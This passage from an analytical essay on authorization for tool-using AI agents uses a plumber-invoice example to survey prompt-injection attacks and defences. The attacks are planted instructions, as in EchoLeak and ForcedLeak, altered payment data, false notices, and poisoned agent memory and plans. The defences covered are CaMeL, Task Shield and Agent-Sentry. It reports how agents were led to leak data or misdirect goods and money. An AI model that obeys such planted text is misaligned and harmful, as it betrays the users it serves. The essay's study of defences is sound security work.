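Signatures usually protect records of authority, which are different from records of influence. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, recommend keeping two graphs. A delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, from the user through the company that runs the agent to any further agents and tools. A provenance graph records where content came from and where it can go. The plumber's email belongs only in the provenance graph because the user gave the plumber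 no authority. A system needs both graphs to decide whether to allow a tool call, since it has to know what authority is available and whether the content behind the call may trigger its use.

*HDP* (2026) proposes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol for the delegation graph. Its tokens cryptographically link a person's authorization to the chain of agents acting on it, across several handovers, and a recipient can verify the tokens offline. The protocol is so far an individual submission to the IETF, the body that standardizes internet protocols. *HDP* cites a 2025 index of thirty agent systems, only one of which signed its requests cryptographically.

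Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent standard and the mandates that users sign under AP2 apply the same idea to purchases. How much they prove depends on what the user signed. If the mandate names the payee's account and the amount, the bank can show that the transfer matches what the user approved, though few people would notice a wrong account number. If the mandate sets only a limit of 500 euros, the bank can show that the payment was within it, but the agent chose the account.

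In either case, the signature doesn't cover what prompted the agent to act. If the agent had proposed the payment only because of the plumber's line, and the user had signed without knowing this, every signature would still be valid.

### The confused deputy

If a system checks only whether a program has permission to act, another party can induce the program to misuse that permission. In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, with permission to write to files in a protected system directory. A user without that permission asked it to save some output and gave the name of the system's billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy called a program misused in this way a confused deputy. Surapani and colleagues see prompt injection as a version of this problem, in which untrusted content induces the agent to misuse the authority that the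 user gave it.

One traditional remedy is the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. Hardy's user would have needed a capability to name the billing file, and he had none. Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, summarizes a 2016 analysis by Rajani, Garg and Rezk of the limits of this remedy. Capabilities stop attackers from naming a resource they have no right to use, but an attacker can still influence how a program uses a capability it already holds. The attacker might control a value that the program writes, or a condition that decides which action it takes. The program might also start with a privileged capability in its memory and use it later under the attacker's influence.

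The thief's account number resembles an attack through a value, and the plumber's line resembles an attack through a condition. In both cases, the agent is already allowed to make payments from the user's account, so it needs no new permission.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk designed a "full provenance" system that labels each value with the parties that influenced it. When the program reaches a branch, such as "if the bill is overdue, pay it", the system also tracks who influenced the condition. They proved that, in their small programming language, this excludes confused-deputy attacks, apart from influence that the program explicitly endorses. A version that tracked only values missed influence through conditions. FIDES's payment policy has the opposite gap, since it checks what influenced the decision to pay but not where the account number came from.

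Full provenance works well in a small programming language, where each branch has a definite condition. In a language model, any value or decision might depend on the whole context. Once the agent has read the email, the system would have to treat the plumber as an influence on everything that follows. It would then block both honest and dishonest payments unless someone endorsed the exceptions.

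### Gallo's theorem

In October 2026, Gallo proved a theorem about confused deputies that holds for any kind of influence, whether through a value, a condition or a stored message. It limits the authority available at each step between a request and an action, regardless of how the request influenced the action.

Gallo represents a run as a graph of events, with arrows from causes to effects. Each event $e$ has a set $C(e)$ of things it may do, and each member of the set pairs an operation with a resource. Along an ordinary step from $e$ to $e'$, authority can shrink or stay the same but never grow:

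$$C(e') \subseteq C(e)$$

A step that adds authority, such as a new grant from the user, must appear in the graph as an explicit and separately authorized event, and it doesn't count as ordinary. The theorem says that if an effect $e$ descends from a request $q$ through ordinary steps, then

$$C(e) \subseteq C(q)$$

The proof is short. Write the path from the request to the effect as $q = e_0, e_1, \dots, e_n = e$. Each set is contained in the one before it, so

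$$C(e_n) \subseteq C(e_{n-1}) \subseteq \dots \subseteq C(e_0)$$

and the last set is contained in the first. The number of steps and the time between them make no difference. A request that waits in a database for a month has the same limit as one that the agent carries out immediately.

To rule out confused deputies, Gallo needs two premises about the system. The graph must be causally complete, meaning it includes every protected effect and a path to that effect from any request that caused it. The system must also mediate every effect, allowing $e$ to do $p$ only if $p$ is in $C(e)$. Suppose that a request $q$ without authority for $p$ caused a deputy to do $p$ through ordinary steps. Then $p$ is in $C(e)$ by mediation and, by the theorem, also in $C(q)$, which contradicts the assumption that $q$ had no authority for $p$. The proof doesn't cover any way of making payments that the graph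 leaves out.

We can apply this to the plumber's invoice by treating each amount as a separate operation and each bank account as a resource. A request to pay up to 500 euros, with no payee fixed, gives

$$C(q) = \{(\text{pay } a,\ b) : a \le 500,\ b \text{ any account}\}$$

Suppose the agent pays 240 euros into the thief's account $t$. The pair $(\text{pay } 240,\ t)$ belongs to $C(q)$, because the amount is under 500 and the request allows any account. The payment satisfies the theorem, but the plumber gets nothing. If the grant had named the plumber's real account $r$, the set would have been

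$$C(q) = \{(\text{pay } a,\ r) : a \le 500\}$$

and the system would have blocked the transfer to $t$. The user never typed an account number, however, so $r$ would have to come from somewhere reliable, such as a list of saved payees. If the agent had copied it from the altered invoice into the grant, the grant would have authorized the theft.

Under either grant, the theorem rules out paying an invoice for 620 euros. It doesn't rule out the payment prompted by the plumber's line, or the one the recovery routine made by accident after the crash. Both were for 240 euros and went to the right account, which the request allowed.

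### Whose authority limits the payment?

This example treats the email as data that the agent finds, with no authority of its own. But someone sent the email, and that event also helped to cause the payment. If we add it to the graph, the payment has two lines of ancestry, one from the user and one from the sender. Gallo's rule for an ordinary event with several immediate causes is that it keeps only the authority they all share:

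$$C(e) \subseteq \bigcap_{p \in \mathrm{Pred}(e)} C(p)$$

Here $\mathrm{Pred}(e)$ is the set of immediate causes of $e$. The plumber has no authority to make payments from the user's account, so the shared set contains no such payments, and the agent could not pay even an honest invoice.

To allow honest payments, the designer would have to explicitly mark the reading of the invoice as an event that combines the payee and amount from the plumber with the permission to pay from the user. Gallo's system permits such events if someone authorizes them separately. But the path of ordinary steps from the request ends at that event, and the authority granted there limits what follows.

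The plumber's lack of authority should block the payment only if his line set the agent's goal, because the line was then itself a request. Gallo's theorem can then rule out the payment, but only after someone has established that the line caused the payment.

Gallo is careful about this. The model has a separate relation for a request that really is the cause of an effect in the sense that matters for security. Whenever this relation holds, the request must be an ancestor of the effect. Gallo points out that the reverse doesn't follow, because an earlier event can be an ancestor of an effect without being its cause in this sense. In symbols, with $q \prec e$ meaning that $q$ is an ancestor of $e$:

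$$\text{CausedBy}(e, q) \Rightarrow q \prec e, \qquad \text{but not} \qquad q \prec e \Rightarrow \text{CausedBy}(e, q)$$

Even the stronger relation falls short of purpose, since a request can also cause a payment through a crash.

### Which relations can the records establish?

Another of Gallo's results explains why more detailed records of authority don't close this gap. Suppose a checker reads only part of a situation, and write $f(x)$ for the part it reads in situation $x$. If its verdict $A$ depends only on that part, then

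$$f(x) = f(y) \Rightarrow A(x) = A(y)$$

If the correct verdicts on $x$ and $y$ differ, the checker must be wrong about one of them. Gallo uses this argument to show that a check on authority alone can't enforce rules about the flow of information. The argument also applies to the two agents that pay the plumber, one because of the request and the other because of the line in the email. If their traces are identical, no rule based only on the traces can distinguish the two agents, however many signatures the traces have.

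FIDES can prove more because it changes how the agent works, but even a trusted payment call is not direct evidence that the model was trying to pay the plumber.

The table shows what each kind of record can establish about the payment if the record is accurate.

| Record | Descent from the request | Permission | Match with the request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance graph | Yes | No, unless it includes the grant | In part: it shows which values the agent used and their sources | No |
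| FIDES labels and policy | In part: they show which sources could have had an influence | In part: the call met the system's policy | No | In part: a trusted call rules out untrusted text as its prompt |
| AgentTracer's reconstruction | Usually, for steps in an attack | An estimate | An estimate, based on the action, target and conditions | Only if a rival goal led to steps outside the request |
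| Signed delegation or mandate | For the authority, but not for the agent's decision | Yes, for what the signed terms cover | Only for details that the user signed | No |
| Gallo's authority sets | No: the theorem assumes it | Yes, if the premises hold | Only for details fixed in the grant | No |

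## How do attackers keep the ancestry and change the purpose?

The line in the plumber's email did little harm because the plumber and the user wanted the same payment. An attacker usually wants something else, such as the money or a copy of the inbox. The attacker doesn't need to break the chain between the user's request and the agent's actions to get it, because everything the agent does in a run descends from that request.

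Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, use a notation that makes this easy to see. They write the agent's context at step $t$ as

$$c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)$$

where $p_t$ is what the user typed, $d_t$ is data from outside, $k$ is fixed knowledge and $h_t$ is the stored history. An attacker who plants text in an email adds something to $d_t$, and one who corrupts the agent's memory adds something to $h_t$. Neither touches $p_t$. An auditor who traces the resulting action backwards will find the user's own words, exactly as the user typed them.

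The table sorts attacks by the link they change.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Example with the plumber's invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | The agent's aims during the run | A line in another email makes the agent forward the user's mail after it pays |
| Altered data | A value the agent needs | A thief puts a new account number on the invoice |
| False facts | A condition that decides the agent's next step | The user wants to pay once the job is done, and the plumber falsely reports that it is |
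| Corrupted memory or plans | What the agent takes the user to want, before the task begins | A false note in memory lists the user as wanting every invoice copied to an outside address |

Only planted instructions and corrupted memory or plans give the agent a different aim. When an attacker alters data or supplies false facts, the agent still works toward the user's goal, but the attacker makes that work benefit someone else.

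### Planted instructions

An agent that follows a planted instruction often does the user's task too. For example, a user asks an agent to pay the plumber, and the agent does so, then forwards the user's mail to a stranger. Real causes link the forwarding to the user's request. The agent forwards the mail because of an instruction planted in a message, it reads the message because it is looking for the plumber's invoice, and it looks for the invoice because of the request.

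Aim Labs, a security research group, found an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using material from their mailboxes, files and chats. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) describes an attack that begins when an outsider sends an employee an email, which the employee need not open. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot may retrieve the email along with the relevant documents, follow the instructions in the email, and send sensitive data to the attacker's server. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the fix in May. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

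A full trace of such an attack would lead back from the stolen data to Copilot's answer, then to the retrieved items, including the outside email, and finally to a question the employee really asked. The researchers also got Copilot to leave the email out of the references in its answer, so an auditor would need the system's own log of what it retrieved.

Noma Security found a similar flaw, ForcedLeak, in Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for building agents. Noma reported it on 28 July 2025, and its severity score is 9.4 (The Hacker News, 2025). An attacker could put instructions in the description field of a web form that a company used to collect sales enquiries. The text stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry. The agent then carried out both the employee's query and the attacker's instructions, and sent customer data to an outside server,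 as the technology publisher O'Reilly explains. The server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations, but its registration had expired, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars. Salesforce has since secured the domain and begun enforcing a list of trusted addresses, Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports.

The ForcedLeak trace would have looked even more ordinary, with an employee's request, a customer record, some database queries and traffic to a trusted domain. The ancestry was sound and the destination was permitted. To notice the theft, an auditor would have had to ask why processing one sales enquiry involved sending customer data anywhere.

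Planted instructions resemble second-agent chains, since another person's intention helps determine what the agent does. But Peacocke's neurophysiologist responds to the patient's intention, while the EchoLeak attacker writes the email before the employee asks anything, without knowing what the question will be. The question and the email have separate causal histories that join when Copilot retrieves the email. Tracing the action backward therefore leads to both the user and the attacker, and an auditor who stops at the user will miss the attacker.

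The comparison also fails because a deviant chain brings about something a person intended. The employee never intended to send data to a stranger, so the theft isn't a deviant way of fulfilling their intention. A planted instruction creates a deviant chain in the strict sense only when the instructed action is something the user wanted anyway, as with the plumber's line.

### Altered data

A thief who changes the account number on an invoice needs no new action from the agent. This is what He and colleagues call a data-flow attack, which changes the values in a tool call the agent was going to make anyway. In a control-flow attack, the agent has to use tools that the user's task doesn't need. They consider data-flow attacks generally harder to defend against, since the user's task requires the tools involved and an operator can't block the attack by removing them.

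There are several ways to do this with the plumber's invoice for 240 euros:

| Change to the invoice | What the agent does | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|
| A thief replaces the account number | Pays 240 euros to the thief's account | To the thief |
| A thief sends a complete fake in the plumber's name | Pays 240 euros to the thief's account | To the thief |
| The plumber raises the price to 480 euros | Pays 480 euros to the plumber | To the plumber, who gets 240 euros too much |
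| A middleman replaces the account number, then passes the money on | Pays 240 euros to the middleman's account | To the plumber, a few days late |

In each case the agent searches for an invoice, reads it and pays it within the limit, as the user asked. When the plumber inflates the price, even the email and account number are really his. The invoice doesn't match the work he did, but nothing in the inbox would show this.

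Criminals have combined false invoices with planted instructions. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that on 22 October 2026, the company Sublime Security observed emails with fake invoices for about $88,000. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the target company, invented earlier replies in the thread and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. Most of the recipients were financial controllers. The emails also contained instructions, invisible to human readers, for AI agents that summarize or act on email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, another security company, found phishing emails aimed at both people and their AI assistants.

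If a controller had asked an agent to pay that week's invoices and the agent had paid one of these, the trace would have led from the payment to the invoice and then to the controller's request. The trace would have included the hidden text only if the log stored the email as the agent received it. If the log stored only what the controller saw on screen, the payment would have looked like ordinary invoice fraud.

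Altered data only partly resembles consequential deviance. The agent makes the payment call it meant to make, and things go wrong on the way to the intended result. But in the wild pigs case the victim died, as the gunman intended. When a thief gets the money, the plumber gets nothing, so this is a plain failure, like a shot that misses. The middleman variant is the closest match of the four, because the plumber does get his money, but by a route that neither the user nor the agent had in mind.

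Where the fault lies also depends on which intention we consider. For the intention to get the plumber paid, the fault comes after the payment call, when the money arrives in the wrong account. For the narrower intention to pay a particular account number, the call succeeds, and the fault lies in how the agent came to have that intention. That would make it tertiary deviance, like the wrong digit in the agent's notes.

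### False facts

Some requests leave a choice open and let outside information settle it. In an example from He and colleagues, a user tells an agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English and Bob otherwise. Anyone who controls the page can decide which of them gets the email. He and colleagues accept this because the user gave the page that role. They designed their defence for attacks that need more influence, such as one that sends the email to Carol. They also exclude requests that hand over the whole decision, such as telling an agent to complete a to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit.

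False facts therefore give an attacker only the options that the task leaves open, but these can still cause serious harm. In *We regret to inform you the agent did exactly what you asked* (Kaplan, 2026), a contractor at a fictional warehouse has permission to publish notices about closed loading bays. The contractor posts a false notice directing the day's shipment to an external pickup bay. When an employee asks the company's AI assistant to prepare the shipment for its scheduled carrier, the assistant reads the notice, unlocks the cage and moves the goods to the external bay. The contractor's crew then drives away with 50 televisions.

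Kaplan, who works for the security company Origin, uses the story to criticize the common test of whether an action follows from what the user requested. Moving a shipment can follow from a request to prepare it. But the test doesn't show whether the source of the information that shaped the action had the authority to shape it. The contractor was allowed to report on the state of the loading bays, but the assistant used that report to decide who could collect the televisions.

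Kaplan also built a small demonstration with a model that answers employees' questions from the five most relevant company notices. Five false notices for each of 50 facts changed all 50 answers, although a single notice wasn't always enough. Kaplan admits that the set-up was contrived. The false notices also told the reader to ignore older entries, so the demonstration mixed false facts with planted instructions, which a real attacker would have no reason to separate.

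The theft of the televisions resembles consequential deviance in the same limited way as the altered invoice. The assistant moved the goods as it meant to, but the carrier never got them. Armstrong's suggestion excludes the wild pigs because they played no part in the gunman's reasoning, but it helps less here. The contractor's false notice was part of the assistant's reasoning and made the wrong route part of its plan, so events went according to plan until the crew arrived. Lumer's test works better, because the assistant would not have moved the goods if it had known that the notice was false.

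### Corrupted memory and plans

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next so that users don't have to repeat themselves. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice. An agent with memory could store the false preference and forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

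Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that current agents have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from, and that they treat entries as trusted knowledge when they retrieve them. An auditor who traced the forwarding in a later session back one step would therefore find a note about the user's wishes, and the stranger's aim would look like the user's own. This is harder to detect than planted instructions, where the auditor can at least see a stranger's email in the trace.

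Companies already use a version of this for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries behind website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one sends the user's assistant a ready-made prompt with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. A log could easily record this prompt as the user's request, since the user's click sent it.

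Yang and colleagues measured how a single exposure to an attacker's text affects an agent's later tasks. They joined tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used for FIDES, into sequences. Each task was a new session with a fresh context but the same memory. The main experiment had 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks. An agent running GPT-5.6-Luna saw the attacker's text once, in a tool's output during the first task. The researchers checked whether the text had reached the agent's memory, how often the agent retrieved it later, and how often the agent did what the attacker wanted. They ran the experiment with five memory systems, then repeated it with text that another model had refined against each system.

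| Memory system | Text reached memory (% of runs) | Agent retrieved it (% of later tasks) | Attack succeeded (% of later tasks) | Attack succeeded with refined text (% of later tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 |

When the agent retrieved the unrefined text, it acted on the text less than a quarter of the time. So an auditor who finds a false entry in the context can't assume it caused what the agent did next.

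The false entry could also multiply, because the agent sometimes stored a record of acting on it, and that record could then serve as a precedent. With A-MEM and the refined text, 13.3% of the retrievals that included the attacker's message contained only later copies, and 49.6% contained both copies and the original. An auditor who traces an action back to a copy will find the agent's own past work. To trace the copy back to the original text, the auditor needs a record of what the agent had in its context when it stored the copy.

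The attack was weaker when the agent had more to remember. In a harder test, the researchers mixed tasks from different domains and first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations. The attack succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But with Memora, it still succeeded at least once in 45.2% of runs.

An attacker can also corrupt a plan within a single task. Patlan and colleagues tested this on Agent-E, a web agent that lists its subtasks in advance and checks its progress against the list. They assumed that the attacker could add steps to the stored plan, and tried to make the agent send the user's private data to an outside site. Steps unrelated to the user's task never worked, while steps on the same topic worked in 35.6% of attempts. The rate rose to 53.3% when the researchers added intermediate steps that made sending the data look like a means to the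 user's goal. The agent used GPT-4o, and preliminary experiments suggested that stronger reasoning models may resist the attack better.

This result is a problem for Yao's proposal that courts should check whether a chain of subgoals connects the user's goal to the harmful step, because the most successful attacks supplied such a chain.

Corrupted memory and plans resemble tertiary deviance, because the fault comes before the agent forms its intention. Fred filled in the space for b competently, but he meant to fill in b only because of an earlier slip. An agent can act just as competently on a false note about its user. The kind of feedback Adams describes won't reveal the mistake, because the agent checks its action against the false note, and the two match.

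But Fred made the mistake himself, whereas an attacker chooses what the false note says. Fred also gets the right answer by luck, while a corrupted memory usually leads to something the user doesn't want. A closer parallel would be a plumber who plants a note saying that the user wants the plumber's bills paid on the day they arrive. If that happens to be true, the agent will do what the user wants, but only by luck, as with Fred.

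### When the deviant route is reliable

Several philosophers tried to define deviance as a departure from what normally happens, because accidents like the climber losing his grip or the pigs stampeding rarely produce the intended result twice. This definition can miss attacks, because an attacker can make the deviant route work every time.

The middleman who passes on the plumber's money shows the problem for Shepherd's definition. In the earlier invented figures, an agent that copied the account number from the invoice paid the right person in 97 of 100 situations. If the agent copies the middleman's number equally well, and the middleman passes on a share $r$ of the payments, the plumber gets his money with frequency

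$$f(\text{middleman}) = 0.97 \times r$$

The middleman chooses $r$, whereas in an accident it depends on chance. If he always passes the money on, $r = 1$ and his route is as reliable as the honest one, so requiring that a pathway usually succeed doesn't distinguish them. He can also pass everything on for a year and then keep one large payment, which nobody could have predicted from his success rate up to then.

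A check against past behaviour has the same weakness. Kaplan suggests comparing an action with the agent's history, for example by looking at whether the agent has used a carrier 41 times or only once. This would catch a middleman who arrives after the monitoring starts. But if he was there first, his account number is the one in the agent's history, and the check would flag the first invoice with the plumber's real number.

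Bishop's sensitivity condition doesn't depend on what is normal, but attackers can get around a careless version of it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) gave six models false memories about their users and then set them new tasks. Once a false memory was in the context, it affected the agent's actions in 60% to 89% of related tasks, but in only 6% to 17% of unrelated ones. An auditor who replaced the request with an unrelated one would usually see the unwanted action disappear, and might conclude that the action came from the request. The request did contribute, by making the memory relevant, but the aim came from the attacker.

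Lumer's question still gives the right answer about the middleman, since an agent that knew about him would presumably not have used his account number. One of Mele and Moser's conditions does too. It compares the actual process with the one that the agent's evidence made likely. But both depend on what the agent knew or would have done, which a record of successful payments doesn't show.

Peacocke's neurophysiologist is also reliable by design. Bishop's objection to that case doesn't depend on the route being unusual, so it applies to the middleman too. The middleman decides whether the plumber gets his money, no matter how regularly it arrives.

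## Can an action be checked against a plan or the request?

Mele and Moser required an agent to follow a plan and to be guided by it. Developers have built two kinds of check that resemble this condition. In the first, the agent must write its plan before it reads anything a stranger could have written. In the second, the agent chooses its steps as it goes, and a separate check compares each step with the user's request.

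### Writing the plan first

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, the best-known system of the first kind, in 2025. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, it divides the agent's work between two language models. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. For the plumber's invoice, the program might look like this:

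```
message = search_inbox("invoice from the plumber")
amount  = ask_quarantined_model("total due", message)
account = ask_quarantined_model("account number", message)
if amount <= 500:
    pay(account, amount)
```

The run then has four stages:

1. The interpreter searches the inbox and stores the plumber's email as `message`, with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns 240 and an account number. The interpreter stores both, and they inherit the email's labels.
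3. The interpreter compares 240 with the limit.
4. Before it makes the payment call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that looks at the call, its values and their labels. The function either allows the call or refuses it and gives a reason.

CaMeL's labels work much like those in FIDES. But in FIDES the main model chooses each step after the previous one has finished, while CaMeL's planning model chooses every step before the interpreter opens the inbox. CaMeL's quarantined model returns answers in a constrained format, such as an email address. The quarantined model in *SPA* (2026), a later design that also plans first, does the same.

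*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states that CaMeL lets outside data influence the order and choice of tool calls only by affecting which of the program's existing branches the interpreter takes. The line telling any AI assistant to pay at once therefore ends up inside `message`, where it can at most distort the amount or the account number. It can't have prompted the payment call, because that call was already in the program.

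An auditor who compares an ordinary run with a written plan still has to check whether the plan guided the run. In CaMeL it does, because the interpreter does only what the program specifies. The auditor can also read the program before it runs. Suppose training has given the planning model a habit of making transfers, and the user asks only for a list of unpaid bills. A payment call in the program would reveal the habit, even though the labels would not.

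CaMeLoT automates this kind of reading. It translates the program into a finite set of states and checks every possible path against a list of rules before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and tries to repair the program. The rules can also require that something eventually happens, such as a security ticket being closed. CaMeL's own policies can't easily express this because they apply to one call at a time. But when the user has asked for the plumber to be paid, a planning model with the habit would write the same program as one without it.

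### What planning first costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, the benchmark Costa and colleagues used to test FIDES. It combines user tasks with attackers' goals to produce 629 attack cases (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *AgentVisor*). In each case, the agent encounters planted instructions while working for the user, and scoring code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

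The security results agree closely. He et al. tried four styles of attack on CaMeL with two different models, and none succeeded. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports no successful attacks in any of the 629 cases. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) added tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended work, and found in *Agent-Sentry* that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks.

However, the agent completes far fewer tasks with CaMeL. In tests by He and colleagues, an agent running Gemini 2.5 completed 57.6% of tasks undefended and 38.0% with CaMeL when it was not under attack. With Llama 3.3, the rate fell from 59.8% to 37.0%. CaMeL's rate was about 30% in the other two comparisons. Under attack, the difference almost disappeared with Gemini 2.5 (42.7% against 42.5%), because the attacks also kept the undefended agent from finishing some of its tasks.

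CaMeL also makes a model process several times as many tokens (units of text), though estimates vary. The estimate from He and colleagues is about five times as many. In their detailed measurements under one attack, CaMeL used about eleven times as many input tokens with Gemini 2.5 and four times as many with Llama 3.3. The average Gemini run took 165 seconds instead of 11. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a smaller increase with GPT-4o, to 2.8 times the input tokens on the median task.

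The lost tasks fail mostly because the planning model has to predict what the agent will find, and many tasks depend on things nobody could predict. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that developers had so far applied such methods only in simple settings with a small set of well-defined actions. Better planners may recover some of the loss. The models in He and colleagues' comparison are now fairly old, and when Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to groups of agents, they found that the extension reduced utility less with more capable models.

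### The altered invoice

When a thief changes the account number on the plumber's invoice, CaMeL's plan does not change. The interpreter finds the email, the quarantined model correctly extracts the number printed there, and the program calls the payment tool. Whether the thief gets the money depends on the policy in stage 4.

Nikolaou and colleagues give a strict example. In their notation, $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path", and a value is tainted if it comes from an untrusted source:

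$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

This would stop the thief, but it would also block payment of every invoice that arrives by email. A developer could instead require only that the account be on the user's list of saved payees.

| Policy | Honest invoice, saved plumber | Honest invoice, new plumber | Thief's account number | Plumber inflates the price to 480 euros |
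|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Account must be a saved payee | Pays | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Payee and amount must both be trusted | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

None of these policies makes the agent pay both honest invoices and refuse both dishonest ones. The saved-payee policy is probably the most useful, but it relies on the list being right. If the middleman who passes on the plumber's money got his own number onto the list last year, he would keep receiving the payments.

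Some systems let the plan make exceptions by declaring specific untrusted data acceptable. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agent programs, proves that a plan without such exceptions cannot violate the policy, even if an attacker has fully compromised the model that wrote the plan. The two attacks that succeeded in its tests both used data that the plan had declared acceptable.

This resembles the problem that Di Nucci raised for Mele and Moser, that a deviant case can fit even a detailed plan. CaMeL's program specifies exactly which tools to use and in what order, but it leaves the payee to be filled in later, so a thief who controls that value could redirect the payment without changing the plan.

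A plan with many branches constrains an agent less. An agent that works by clicking through websites can't know in advance what each page will show, so its plan has to cover many possibilities. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) studied attacks in which false content on a page leads the agent down a branch already in its plan. A fixed plan gave hardly any protection. On 101 tasks, the attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against an agent with a fixed plan and 94.4% against one without.

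Their own system, COBRA, also fixes limits for each branch in advance, such as which sites the agent may contact and which values it may send. If the request lacks a critical value and no source authorized by the plan can supply it, COBRA asks the user before the run starts. No attack on these tasks succeeded against COBRA, and it kept 97% of the fixed-plan agent's ability to do ordinary tasks. In the plumber's case, COBRA would probably have to ask the user for the account number, which is safe but leaves the user to supply a number they wanted the agent to find.

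A fixed plan can also fail when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. Text planted in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as data. The third agent received it as part of its request, so its planning model wrote a program that also emailed the data to an outsider. Every agent followed its plan, but the third had acquired its plan in the wrong way, which is close to tertiary deviance. In a broader test, 0.2% of such attacks succeeded against individually protected agents and 12.9% against unprotected ones. None succeeded once the researchers made the agents pass instructions and data through separate channels.

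### Does the step help the user?

The second kind of check leaves the agent free to change its plan. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) proposed an early and influential version in *The Task Shield*. Task Shield checks whether an instruction contributes to something the user wants, whereas most defences at the time looked for instructions that seemed harmful.

A language model first extracts the user's tasks from the request. It then does the same for every instruction in the agent's messages and in the outputs of its tools, and treats each proposed tool call as an instruction too. For each instruction $e$ and user task $t$, it gives a score $s(e,t)$ between 0 and 1 for how much $e$ helps to achieve $t$. If $T_u$ is the set of user tasks, Task Shield counts $e$ as misaligned when

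$$\sum_{t \in T_u} s(e,t) = 0$$

Task Shield blocks misaligned tool calls and reminds the agent of the user's objectives. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the most effective of three attacks succeeded in 47.7% of cases without Task Shield and 2.1% with it. Under that attack, the agent also completed more of the users' tasks with Task Shield (69.8%) than without it (50.1%).

Any contribution to the user's tasks is enough for an action to pass, since only a total of zero counts as misaligned. The payment prompted by the plumber's line passes because the user wants to pay the plumber. In effect, Task Shield tests whether there is a normative reason for the action, and the debt to the plumber is such a reason regardless of what caused the agent to pay. Jia and colleagues also discuss a user who asks an agent to complete a to-do list. The items on the list then become the user's tasks, and it is hard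 to see how the test could exclude an item that a stranger had added.

Another weakness is that Task Shield's judge reads the same outside text as the agent, so an attacker can try to manipulate both. AgentVisor's judge never sees that text. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a short, structured history of earlier calls. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call's goal fits the user's, and whether the call's values match what the user specified or the history established. If a call fails a check, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to revise it. Attacks on AgentVisor succeeded in 0.65% of cases, and the average loss of utility was 1.45%.

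The revised call goes ahead without a second check, which seems risky even if it rarely caused trouble in the tests. The judge also can't open the plumber's email. This prevents the email from manipulating its decision, but limits what it can learn about the invoice, such as whether the account number looks odd.

### Does the step resemble legitimate ones?

Sequeira and Iqbal's Agent-Sentry learns from earlier runs what an agent normally does. For each tool call, it records whether each value came from the request, a trusted tool or an untrusted one. It then applies up to three checks:

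1. A classifier looks at the pattern of the call, such as which tools came before it and how many of its values came from untrusted sources. It allows the call, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
2. For ambiguous calls, Agent-Sentry looks up sensitive values, such as payees, in a list from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the call if the values are on the list and came from trusted sources.
3. A language model judges the remaining calls by comparing them with the user's request and with short extracts from the outside text.

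Agent-Sentry records where values came from, so it can distinguish cases that a list of approved contacts can't. In one test, a user asks an agent to delete a calendar event, and planted text tells it to email Lily, who is a legitimate contact in other tasks. A list would have to either include Lily and allow the attack, or exclude her and block legitimate messages to her. Agent-Sentry traces her address to an untrusted source, and its judge then determines that the user never asked to email anyone.

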